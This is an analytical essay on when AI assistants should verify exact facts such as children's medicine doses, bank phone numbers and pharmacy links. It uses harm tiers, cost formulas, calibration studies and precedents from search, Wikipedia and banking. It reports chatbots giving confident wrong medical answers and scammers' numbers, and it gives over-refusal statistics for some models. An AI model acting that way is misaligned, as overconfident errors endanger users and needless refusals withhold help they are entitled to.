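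Nobody seems to have counted injuries from AI dose errors. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (2026) says that poison control centres and emergency departments have seen patients who acted on chatbots' advice about drug interactions, but it gives no rate. Many cases may also go unnoticed because, as Draelos and colleagues point out, people are unlikely to search a patient's chat history after a medical catastrophe.

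### What can verify a dose

For a medicine sold without a prescription, the best starting point is the official label for the exact product, because a blog or general drug page may give a dose for the same ingredient at a different strength. In the United States, the DailyMed website publishes these labels. European regulators approve a "summary of product characteristics" for each medicine.

National formularies, such as the British National Formulary for Children, are reference works for prescribers, and they help when the dose depends on purpose, age or weight. The Leipzig researchers used a German dosing database together with the product summaries for their study of kidney function. When the two sources disagreed, the researchers preferred the more recent one, and if that didn't settle it, they consulted clinical guidelines, original studies or the European Medicines Agency. An assistant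 would need a similar rule for choosing between official sources.

A calculator should then do the arithmetic and reject any input or answer outside set limits. For the 12 kg child, a tenfold error would turn 180 mg into 1,800 mg, or 150 mg/kg, and a calculator with an upper limit of 15 mg/kg would reject that dose.

The same limit would miss a mix-up between pounds and kilograms. The child weighs about 26.5 pounds, and if the parent enters 26.5 kg, the calculator returns about 397 mg. That is 15 mg/kg for the entered weight but 33 mg/kg for the child's actual weight. Comparing weight with age would catch the error. In the survey by Alqahtani and colleagues, children aged one to two averaged 11.2 kg, with a standard deviation of 2.1 kg, so a weight of 26.5 kg at that age is almost certainly a mistake.

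A calculator can't detect that a parent has picked up the wrong bottle, so the assistant has to ask for the strength printed on the bottle and should repeat it next to the volume in its answer. A parent who reads "5.6 ml of the liquid with 160 mg in 5 ml" can at least check that strength against the label.

Extracting the inputs from an ordinary message is difficult too. Kousar and colleagues wrote a simple program that searched each question for the drug, dose and timing and then applied the label rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. The label rules were clear, but people described their doses in too many ways for the program to handle. A language model is better at reading such messages, so a sensible arrangement is for the model to collect the details, the user to confirm them, and the calculator to apply the limits.

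The details the assistant should ask for depend on the question. If an adult wants another dose of acetaminophen, it needs to know the product, its strength, and the amount and time of every dose in the past 24 hours. It should also ask about cold and flu remedies, because many of them contain acetaminophen. For a child, it also needs to know the weight and age. Age can change the answer completely because, as Draelos and colleagues note, a baby under three months with a fever above 38 °C needs emergency care. For a prescription medicine, the assistant should ask about the purpose, kidney function, other medicines and the prescriber's instructions.

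Sometimes the user can't even identify the product. In Digital Health Insights' *One pill, three chatbots, four answers* (2026), a journalist describes using AI tools to identify tablets that looked unfamiliar. ChatGPT, given a photograph, said they were 800 mg ibuprofen. Claude first suggested atenolol, a heart medicine, and then 200 mg ibuprofen. Google's AI summary, working from the markings the journalist typed in, correctly named the antidepressant citalopram, 40 mg. The pharmacist settled the matter by comparing the tablets with those in the bottle she had used to fill the prescription. The journalist missed one dose, but a patient who trusted the wrong answer could have taken the tablets on the wrong schedule.

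A second AI model is a weaker check than a label or a calculator. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested whether GPT-5, GPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini could spot errors in 60 prescriptions for children. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and only 23 prescriptions got a correct answer from all four models in both test languages. Disagreement between models can be a useful warning, but it would happen so often that many cases would still need a pharmacist or a reliable reference to settle them.

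### Where countries disagree

Official sources in different countries can give different dosing advice for the same child. According to Alqahtani and colleagues, New Zealand's formulary for children, which draws on the British one, allows ibuprofen from the age of one month, up to 30 mg/kg a day. US guidance allows it from six months, up to 40 mg/kg a day. The daily maximum for a 12 kg child is therefore 360 mg in New Zealand and 480 mg in the US. For a three-month-old baby, the New Zealand formulary gives a dose, while US guidance advises against ibuprofen.

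The adult limit on British packets of 500 mg paracetamol tablets is eight tablets in 24 hours, but the limit on the US label for Tylenol Extra Strength, which contains the same amount of the same drug, is six. Neither limit is an error, so an assistant that reported a conflict between them would worry the user without helping.

The assistant should ask where the medicine was bought, so that it checks the right label, and where the user is, so that it gives the right local advice and emergency services. An American who buys paracetamol in London also needs to know that it is the same drug as the Tylenol they brought from home, because they might otherwise take a full dose of each.

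## When stricter checking is worth its cost

An assistant that isn't certain of a fact can state it anyway, refer the user to the official source, or check it first. Checking slows the answer and sometimes blocks a correct one, so it is worth doing only where an error would do enough damage.

### The break-even point

Suppose a right answer is worth B to the user, a wrong one costs L, and a referral is worth R. If the chance that the answer is right is p, stating it is worth, on average,

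pB − (1 − p)L

The assistant should answer if this is at least R, which happens when

p ≥ (L + R) / (L + B)

If a right answer is worth 1, a referral might be worth 0.6, because it usually gets the user to the fact but leaves them some work. Wrong opening hours might be worth -2, because the user wastes a trip, and a wrong phone number for a bank might be worth -500.

| Fact | Cost of an error (L) | Chance of being right needed | Errors tolerated |
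|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's opening hours | 2 | 87% | About 1 in 8 |
| Bank's phone number | 500 | 99.92% | About 1 in 1,250 |

The 500 is an illustration, but it isn't extreme. Many wrong numbers reach a dead line or a stranger and waste only the caller's time. Suppose a right number saves the caller a dollar's worth of time. If one wrong number in ten reached a scammer who took $5,000, and the rest did almost no harm, the average loss per wrong number would be about $500, or 500 times the value of a right one.

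The acceptable error rate also depends on the quality of the referral. If the referral were worth 0.9 instead of 0.6, the user would gain little from getting the number directly, so giving it would be justified only if the assistant made no more than about one error in 5,000.

### Adding a check

Now let the assistant run a check that costs C and passes a share q of its answers. Of the answers that pass, a share p′ are right. The assistant states those and gives a referral for the rest, which is worth

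q[p′B − (1 − p′)L] + (1 − q)R − C

Suppose 95% of unchecked answers are right, the check passes 90% of answers, and only one in 10,000 of the answers it passes is wrong. The delay and computing it requires count as a loss of 0.15.

| What the assistant does | Value for opening hours | Value for a bank's number |
|---|---|---|
| Answers unchecked | 0.85 | −24.05 |
| Refers the user | 0.60 | 0.60 |
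| Checks first | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With these figures, the assistant should answer at once if the harm from an error is below about 3, and check first if it is between about 3 and 2,300. Above that, even one error in 10,000 is too many, and the assistant should refer the user.

A bad check can be worse than none. If one in 1,000 bank numbers that passed the check were wrong, stating them would be worth about 0.5 on average, which is less than a referral, even if the check took no effort. Comparing a number with the page the assistant cited takes little effort and passes most answers, but it also passes planted numbers, so p′ may be barely higher than p.

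### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues proposed a similar rule for testing models in 2025. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the formula above with B = 1 and R = 0. The penalty is 1 point at 50% confidence, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams work this way, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and older versions of the American SAT.

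At 99.92%, the penalty would be about 1,250 points, so a thousand right bank numbers wouldn't make up for one wrong one.

The proposal doesn't require the penalty to match the real harm, and a test with an arbitrary threshold is still fair as long as the model is given the scoring. But customers rarely tell an assistant how sure they need it to be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledge this and show how much the stakes vary by comparing an invented meaning for an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift, which is more harmful. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines of December 2025 ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but didn't specify the size of the gaps. The decision rule depends on those gaps, and in practice the developer would have to set them.

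One attempt to do so is *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for error. AI judges looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would do the most and the least damage. A statistical model turned these choices into a penalty for each question, and people rated a selection to check the judges. The resulting threshold is the one derived above, except that it counts a needless refusal as a loss instead of a smaller gain. The method is good at ranking harms, but it can't establish that a wrong bank number is 500 times as bad as a right one is good.

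### Whether a model knows when it is right

The rule also requires an estimate of p, and the obvious source is the model's own confidence. At 99.92%, that confidence would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, and the model would have to act on it.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested the second condition at much lower stakes. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 short factual questions, with instructions explaining how errors and abstentions would be scored. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored better. Scores improved when each model answered twice and withheld answers that disagreed. This method is less promising for doses, because GPT-5.6-terra tended to repeat its dosing mistakes.

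Other studies differ on whether models respond to stated penalties at all. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found frontier models "effectively penalty-blind". *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for errors, but models declined to answer at nearly the same rate throughout, according to a review in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). Results improved when the researchers applied the threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence. Training also helps. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained models with rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones, and models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to adapt to any penalty. A developer who wants special caution about phone numbers may therefore do better to build it into the system than to ask for it in a prompt.

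Stated confidence is unreliable near the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an OpenAI model's answers in the 90–100% confidence range had an average stated confidence of about 98%, but only about 82% were right. That 18% error rate is more than 200 times what the bank example allows. An Anthropic model was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. The share of errors made with high confidence varied with the scoring method, but there were many such errors under every method.

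A model's confidence is also a poor guide to which facts need checking. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. An assistant that relied on its own confidence might therefore give a small pharmacy's number without checking it but hesitate over a national emergency line.

Training can make a model's confidence more informative. After the training described in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's remaining errors were low-confidence answers. But greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

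Even a well-calibrated model would be hard to certify for this purpose. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.08% of its answers are wrong, a tester would need about 3,750 answers with no mistakes. A benchmark of 200 questions is too small to reliably distinguish 99% accuracy from 99.9%.

For now, most of the certainty about a bank's number has to come from outside the model. The formula is still useful to a developer, who can estimate L for a class of facts, measure how many errors a given check misses, and see whether that is few enough.

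### When a refusal sends the user somewhere worse

A user who doesn't get a number will usually keep looking. The traveller who tried to call Swiss had already tried the airline's own channels when she turned to Google. If the user's next source is wrong 1% of the time, a referral is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 500, or about −4, and the assistant should answer if it is at least 99% sure. More generally, the assistant only has to be as reliable as whatever source the user would find instead.

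This objection is sound against bare refusals but weak against checking. Under the same assumption, checking first is worth about 0.3, compared with −4 for a referral and −24 for an unchecked answer, which strengthens the case for checking. The objection is also a reason for referrals to link to the exact contact page, so that the user doesn't have to search.

Over-refusal, or declining questions the model could have answered, makes a model less useful. The rates published by Lei and colleagues imply that Gemini 3.6 Flash declined about 23% of answerable questions and GPT-5.6 Sol about 3%. On the answerable questions they attempted, Gemini was right 80% of the time and GPT 77%. The two models don't know the same things, but the small difference suggests that Gemini's extra refusals were not well targeted at the questions it was likely to get wrong. Gemini still scored higher overall, partly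 because it declined 92% of the questions that had no proper answer, compared with 62% for GPT.

Older assistants erred in the other direction on health questions. For an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They counted an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm, according to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026).

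CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic and 19.6% highly so. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The other answers sounded confident and carried few caveats.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so ordinary questions would probably have produced fewer bad answers. They also ran the test in February 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models. The results don't mean that the chatbots should have refused half the questions, since a correct answer was available for many of them. But nothing in the audit suggests that excessive caution was the main problem.

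### Warnings on everything

An assistant can answer with a warning instead of refusing, but developers have been moving away from such warnings. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions, asking each question three times, and looked for statements that the model was not a qualified professional.

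| Models from | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The count also excluded advice to see a doctor, which a patient may find more useful than a reminder that the assistant is an AI.

The disclaimers rarely accompanied directly actionable facts. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of those about mental health, but only 2.5% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its mental health answers and 0.3% of its medication answers. The decline in disclaimers has therefore taken little protection away from people asking about doses.

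Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. Adapting the disclaimer is easier to defend than always including one, because a sentence that appears under every answer can't help a user tell good answers from bad ones.

The hedges that models add unprompted aren't much better. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, so a user who relied on hedges would have accepted most of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging separated right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A parent who asks about a dose without giving the medicine's strength needs a warning about the missing detail. When a question lacked an essential detail, the models that answered anyway mentioned the gap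 or stated their assumption only 5.7% of the time.

None of these studies measured whether people act on an assistant's warnings. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* mentions users who disregard low-confidence warnings as a reason to withhold weak answers, but doesn't estimate how many do. Podqi found warnings in only 9% of the shopping answers that contained a risky site, so there were few to study.

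The nearest evidence comes from hospitals, where software alerts doctors to possible drug errors as they prescribe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, of which prescribers overrode 88.2%. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode about 92%. Overrides of allergy alerts also became more common at two American academic centres, rising from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, according to a study cited in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*.

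Doctors who override an alert may still act on it. Those in the Saudi study had to give a reason for overriding, and in about 60% of cases they said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. Many alerts were also irrelevant. When pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed overrides, they recommended something different in only 3.2% of cases.

Dismissing false alarms can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how this leads clinicians to miss true alerts, and the review of allergy alerts adds that fatigue with one kind of alert can spread to others. Dose alerts seem especially vulnerable to this habit. They made up 41% of the 11,350 overridden alerts in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, and staff were less likely to respond to them appropriately.

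Yet hospitals have reason to keep the alerts, because research has linked such systems to reductions of up to 81% in medication errors among inpatients. A warning that people usually dismiss can still help if they heed it when it matters.

Alert fatigue is a better argument against applying the same caution everywhere than against stricter rules for assistants. At the teaching hospital, one pair of blood thinners set off 49.8% of the alerts, so refining a single rule could have removed a large share of them. An assistant can leave warnings off a summary of a novel or a number it has confirmed, and save them for specific dangers, such as a cold remedy that also contains acetaminophen. If it can't confirm a bank's phone number, leaving the number out protects even the users who skip warnings. Doctors who see dozens of alerts a week may also behave differently from someone who asks an assistant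 for a phone number twice a year, so the override rates don't carry over directly.

### Trust in a verified mark

If an assistant marks some facts as verified, users may stop checking them. Suppose half of users would check an unmarked number and none would check a marked one. The mark then doubles the expected harm from each remaining error, so verification has to remove more than half of the errors to make users safer.

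A proper check against the bank's own page should easily meet that threshold, but a check against whatever page the assistant cited might not. Users may also think the mark means more than the check established, for example by taking a pharmacy's licence as proof of careful prescribing. They may also assume that an unmarked statement was approved because it is next to a marked one in the same answer.

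An assistant can reduce these risks by stating what it checked instead of showing a badge. If a phone number is labelled "From the bank's contact page, checked today", the user knows where it came from and how to confirm it. Users can also spot a weak check, since few people would trust an airline's number after reading that it came from a PDF on a university's file-sharing drive. Nobody seems to have tested whether users respond differently to these labels than to badges.

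### Harms that the tiers leave out

Rules of this kind sort facts into harm tiers. Facts in the same tier require the same level of checking because errors in them can do similar damage. Any set of tiers will have gaps. For example, a tier for doses would not have stopped the harmful answers about playdough and bromide.

A single high standard for every claim wouldn't reliably have stopped them either. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so an assistant could have found a respectable source for the statement. The mistake was applying it to food. Tiers for exact facts have to work alongside the model's ordinary safety training, and developers would need to add classes as they learn of new injuries.

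An estimate of harm only has to be good enough to choose between answering, checking and referring, which is much easier than putting an exact figure on each error. The related complaint that nobody can estimate harm accurately enough to set tiers therefore matters less than it first appears. In the example above, checking would still be the best choice if the harm from a wrong bank number were 100 or 2,000 instead of 500. Near the boundaries between tiers, small errors in the estimate can change the choice, and an error that might kill someone is hard to place on the same scale as a wasted trip to a shop.

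### Models that could check every fact

As checks get easier, the range of facts that an assistant should leave unchecked will probably shrink. In the example, if the penalty for a check fell from 0.15 to 0.05, checking opening hours would also be worthwhile, with a value of 0.91 against 0.85 for answering at once. The objection that a capable model could look up everything it says is therefore partly right.

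Different facts would still need different checks. Any decent local directory will do for a café's opening hours, but not for a bank's phone number. A more capable model may be better at spotting a planted page, but it can't find an official contact page that doesn't exist. Kalai and colleagues argue in OpenAI's summary of their 2025 paper that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or its ability to search and reason, because some questions have no available answer.

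More ability doesn't always bring better judgement about when to decline a question, either. When Lei and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in MiMo V2.5, the model answered 74% of answerable questions correctly, up from 60%. But it declined only 58% of the questions it should have declined, down from 82%, and its overall score fell. Three other models also answered more questions correctly with reasoning on and declined fewer of those they should have, though their overall scores rose slightly or hardly changed.

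### Adults who can check for themselves

Some people would rather have a quick answer and accept the risk that it is wrong. An assistant that withholds a number for an adult's own good can seem patronising, and a careful user can check the number in a minute.

If users reliably checked these details themselves, the assistant could be less strict, but not by much. Suppose half of them catch a wrong phone number for a bank before dialling it. The average harm from an error falls from 500 to 250, and the required certainty falls from 99.92% to 99.84%. If nine in ten caught it, the assistant would still need to be 99.2% sure. Users who have to check the number on the bank's own page also end up doing the work the assistant was supposed to save them.

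A referral also leaves adults free to look elsewhere. Someone who wants an unconfirmed phone number for a restaurant could reasonably have it, if told plainly where it came from. The argument from personal choice is weaker when a mistake would affect someone else. A parent who accepts the risk of a wrong dose accepts it on a child's behalf, and Fernando had not agreed to take calls about refunds and mangoes. When an agent acts on the information, the user may get no chance to check it.

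## Writing rules that match the check to the possible harm

Developers who want some facts checked more strictly have to write down which facts they mean and what the check involves. The instruction "Take extra care with important information" leaves both unclear, so two engineers could follow it faithfully and build quite different assistants.

### The parts of a rule

A usable rule covers a particular kind of fact and gives a test for its harm tier. It also lists the sources that count, how fresh they must be, and what the assistant does if it finds none. For a bank's phone number, the working part might read:

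> When writing the answer, open the contact page on the bank's own domain and take the number from there. Choose the number for the user's country and the department they need. If you can't, link to that page and give no number.

An outsider could compare an answer with the bank's page and tell whether the assistant had complied.

Each rule has to cover a narrow kind of fact. A rule for "contact details" would require the same check for a village museum's phone number as for a bank's, though hardly anyone could profit from diverting the museum's calls.

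One workable way to assign a fact's harm tier is to start with what an accidental error would do. The fact goes in tier 1 if an error would only be a nuisance, tier 2 if it could make the user lose money or a right such as a vote, and tier 3 if it could injure someone. A fact in tier 1 or 2 then moves up one tier if somebody profits from errors, or if the user could neither notice the mistake in time nor undo it.

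A bank's phone number starts in tier 1, because most wrong numbers only waste a call, but moves to tier 2 because of scammers. Payment details start in tier 2 and end in tier 3. This method is cruder than the break-even formula, but it doesn't require a developer to assign a number to every kind of error.

Defining accepted sources by their relationship to the fact is safer than defining them by reputation, since scammers have planted phone numbers on reputable sites. Official sources can also legitimately differ, as British and American paracetamol labels do, so the rule needs an order of preference.

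Freshness can mean how recently a page was edited or how recently the assistant checked it. A directory page opened today may not have been edited since 2019, and a copy of a bank's page saved in spring may be out of date because the bank changed the page in summer. The date of the last edit matters more for a café's opening hours, but the assistant has to check a login address when it answers, because a criminal can register an unowned domain at any moment.

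Without instructions for a failed search, an assistant is likely to use the next best source, such as a third-party directory. Usually it should give a referral instead, but sometimes it should say that the thing doesn't exist, as when a user asks for the official shop of a brand that has none. But someone in danger should always get a number, so if the assistant can't confirm a local crisis line, it should give the country's emergency number, which it is much less likely to get wrong.

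### Five facts worked through

The two tables below apply this procedure to five facts. They are an illustration, and nobody has tested these particular rules.

| Fact | Accidental error | Can the user notice or undo it? | Who gains from errors? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's opening hours | Wasted trip | Notices at the door | Nobody | 1 |
| Bank's phone number | Wasted call | Seldom notices; transfers are hard to recover | Scammers | 2 |
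| Login address | Dead link | Seldom notices a good copy; can change the password if quick | Password thieves | 2 |
| Online pharmacy | Unsafe medicine | Often neither | Illegal sellers | 3 |
| Child's dose | Overdose, or an untreated illness | Often neither | Nobody | 3 |

| Fact | Accepted source | Freshness | If the assistant finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's opening hours | The shop's page or a maintained local listing | Edited in recent months; public holidays checked separately | Give the best available hours, say where they came from, and suggest ringing first |
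| Bank's phone number | Contact page on the bank's own domain, for the right country | Opened for this answer | Link to the contact page, or suggest the number on the bank card |
| Login address | A regulator's register, or the bank's own record of its addresses | Checked for this answer, including redirects | Give no link; suggest the bank's app or the address on a statement |
| Online pharmacy | A licence register that lists the exact domain | Checked for this answer | Name no seller; link to the register |
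| Child's dose | The label for the exact product, with the child's age and weight and the product's strength | Current label for the country of purchase | Give no dose; refer the parent to a pharmacist, or to emergency care if the child seems seriously ill |

An assistant has to confirm the bank's web domain before it copies a phone number from the contact page. If the domain is wrong, the assistant can copy the number perfectly and still send the customer to a scammer.

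Tier 3 adds a second safeguard to the official source. For a pharmacy, the assistant has to match the domain as well as the name, and for a dose, it needs details from the parent and a calculator with limits. The opening-hours rule is deliberately loose because refusing to give a café's hours when they appear only in a local directory would hurt users more than it helped them.

### Why the tier belongs to the item

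Applying stricter settings to every answer about health or money would cover too many questions, although sorting by topic would be simpler. For example, a student who asks how chemists discovered aspirin has asked a medical question, but no one will take a drug because of the answer.

Sorting by topic also misses dangerous items. An answer about passengers' rights after a cancelled flight is legal information, but it may include an airline's phone number. A packing list for a toddler's holiday may give a dose for fever medicine. If each item has its own tier, the assistant can explain the passenger's rights immediately and hold back only the phone number until it has checked it. The same rule can cover links below the answer.

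The drawback is that the software can't identify the items in an answer until the assistant has drafted it. The topic still provides an early hint, so an assistant can start looking for the airline's contact page while it writes about the law. The rule must also account for the likely use, since nobody needs to verify a phone number in a short story. When the use is unclear, the stricter reading is safer.

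### Google's standard for search raters

Google pays people to rate the quality of its search results, and their handbook has long set a higher standard for some pages. Search Engine Land's *In Quality Raters’ Handbook, Google Adds Higher Standards* reported on a leaked edition from June 2013 with a new section called "Your Money or Your Life".

According to Search Engine Land (2022), Google changed its definition of "Your Money or Your Life" content in 2022 to depend mostly on how much harm the content could do to individuals or society, with a table of examples that did and didn't qualify. Google told raters that expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness mattered most for the most sensitive content. It also acknowledged that a trustworthy site can contain low-quality material.

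The new definition is based more on harm and less on topic, but it still doesn't address individual facts. The section heading in Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) still refers to "Topics", and raters still judge pages. A rater could reasonably give high marks to a clear, well-written guide to a bank's services even if the phone number had one wrong digit.

The ratings also don't affect search results directly, as Practical Ecommerce's *‘Your Money or Your Life,’ Defined by Google* explains, though the guidelines suggest what Google wants its ranking software to favour. The standard was already 12 years old when ZeroFox found a scammer's PDF among the top results for a travel business's contact details.

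### Certificates and bans for advertisers

Google has more control over advertisements because it can refuse them before anyone sees them. In 2011, it forfeited $500 million to settle a US investigation into advertisements from Canadian pharmacies that illegally sold prescription drugs to Americans. To advertise on Google, online pharmacies now need a certificate, which in the United States comes from NABP or LegitScript.

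Those rules cover only advertisements, so Google's AI search could still link to illegal pharmacies in 2023. A rule for assistants should cover the item wherever it appears.

Google planned a similar system for technical support but still bans the advertisements. Google (2018) prohibited advertisements for third-party support with consumer technology, including help with accounts and passwords, and promised to verify legitimate providers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Restricts Third-Party Technical Support Providers* found it unclear how the verification would work, and quoted Google's admission that its efforts alone "won't stop all bad actors". Under Google's current policy, *Third-party consumer technical support*, such support still "is not allowed". One likely reason is that computer repairers, unlike pharmacies, generally don't need a licence, so Google has no register to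 consult.

As expected of a rule that works by topic, the ban hurt honest businesses. Phone repair shops in Belgium and the Netherlands reportedly could no longer advertise, while a London repair shop's ads still appeared. A charity lost its ads for community repair events. Search Engine Journal quoted a complaint that Google had rejected ads containing the word "Pixel" under the same policy. Google clarified in its *Update to Other restricted businesses policy on third-party consumer technical support* that a shop could advertise consumer technology even if its page had links related to support.

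Scammers could still get through. The search advertisement with a false Coinbase support line was reported six years after the ban. A ban on a whole category can therefore burden legitimate firms without stopping impostors who disguise what they are selling.

A narrower advertising rule suits assistants better. Google's *Other restricted businesses* bars advertisers covered by its event ticket policy from using terms such as "Official" on their websites unless they have submitted a letter of authorisation. Assistants could similarly call a phone number official only after finding it on the company's own page. That would have stopped one assistant from labelling a scammer's number as Emirates' official hotline. Google also lets advertisers appeal if it has wrongly flagged them as ticket sellers. A legal pharmacy missing from an assistant's approved list would need a similar way to appeal.

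### Wikipedia's rules for medicine and living people

Wikipedia has stricter sourcing rules for two kinds of claim, wherever they appear. Editors must immediately remove any contentious statement about a living person that lacks a good source, even from an article about something else. The policy followed a 2005 scandal over a false biography that linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations and stayed online for about four months.

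Medical claims need strong sources such as review articles and clinical guidelines, preferably from the past five years or so. This standard applies to any claim about treating disease, even in an article about a singer or a vegetable. The policy specifies which claims it covers, which sources are acceptable and how recent they should be, and editors can delete a claim if they find no adequate source.

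Wikipedia's medical style guide goes further for doses and tells editors to leave them out unless they are notable or necessary to the discussion. This makes the articles less useful to patients, but it gives vandals fewer numbers to alter. The rule is sensible for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit and that can't adjust a dose to a reader's weight. An assistant can ask for missing details and consult the right label, so its users would lose more from a complete ban on doses.

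Volunteers enforce these rules, often after a change has gone live. Someone using an assistant may act on a wrong number within seconds, so a correction the next day would be too late.

### Payee-name checks at banks

The closest precedent is in banking, where a mistaken account number can send money to a stranger. Britain's largest banks introduced a check called Confirmation of Payee in 2020. When a customer enters a new payee's name and account details, the customer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether they match. The customer's bank then says that they match, nearly match or don't match, or that the check isn't available. If they nearly match, it also shows the account holder's actual name. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar free check before a customer authorises a transfer.

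This check applies to the account details, whatever the payment is for. It uses the records of the bank that holds the account, so a scammer can't change the result by planting the same false details on many websites. It also distinguishes a failed match from a check that couldn't run. An assistant should do the same, because a user needs different advice when a number isn't on the bank's page than when the page wouldn't load.

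A match shows who owns the account, but the owner may still be a fraudster. Customers can usually pay despite a mismatch warning, so scammers coach victims to ignore it. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, normally up to £85,000. There would be little need for that rule if name checks stopped the fraud.

### What AI developers have published

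OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two values that bear on facts. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and care includes "doing work people can rely on". Both descriptions are too general to settle whether a phone number in a directory is reliable enough for a model to give out.

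In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The "red-line" principles, OpenAI's highest-level commitments, were unchanged. In one of these principles in the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) promised users of products such as ChatGPT "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". The wording clearly suits crisis lines and doses, but the principle includes no criteria for what makes such information trustworthy.

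The 2025 edition was more specific about errors. It gave wrong medication dosages as an example of a mistake in carrying out a task, and said that high-stakes situations "require heightened caution and more explicit expressions of uncertainty". It left the amount of caution, and the situations that called for it, up to the model. The passage was a "guideline", the weakest level of instruction, which context can override without an explicit request from the user. Mowshowitz reports that guidelines still work this way. "Quick, just give me the number" might therefore be enough to override a sourcing rule at this level, while a rule at the next level up would apply unless the user explicitly waived it.

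One of OpenAI's worked examples in that edition comes close to a rule for exact facts. It concerns hashes, which are strings of characters that a program computes from a piece of text and that are useless if one character is wrong. The model could give the hash of "hello" from memory because that hash is widespread on the web. For "gremlin", whose hash is obscure, it should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes.

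Another instruction in the same edition shows why exact facts need their own rule. A model that was unsure of a quantity was supposed to use round numbers or a range. That works for the number of species that died out in the last ice age, but an approximate phone number is useless, and a parent who reads "about 5 to 10 ml" might give twice the right dose.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, leaves even more to judgement. Under it, Claude should avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has, and should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". That description doesn't cover a planted number on a reputable site. The discussion of doctors asking about maximum doses and nurses asking about overdoses is about whether the person might misuse the answer,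 not whether the figure is right.

The constitution lists factors for weighing possible harm, including its severity, its reversibility and how many people it affects. These overlap with the tier test above, but the list doesn't mention whether the user could notice an error or whether anyone profits from it. The list was written mainly for requests that could lead to harm, where the danger can come from a correct answer.

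Under the constitution, Claude should by default "always refer users to relevant emergency services" when a life is at risk, whatever the business using Claude has instructed. The passage doesn't specify where a phone number should come from, so an assistant could obey it and still give a crisis line in another country.

Askell and colleagues also warn against excessive caution, including unnecessary disclaimers and poor answers to medical questions. When a parent asks about a dose, Claude has to balance the risk of giving a wrong figure against the parent's need for a prompt, useful answer. But the constitution leaves room for a sourcing rule, because Anthropic may issue more specific guidelines, and one example it gives is how to weigh search results of differing reliability. Anthropic may not publish all of these guidelines, so a stricter rule for phone numbers could already exist.

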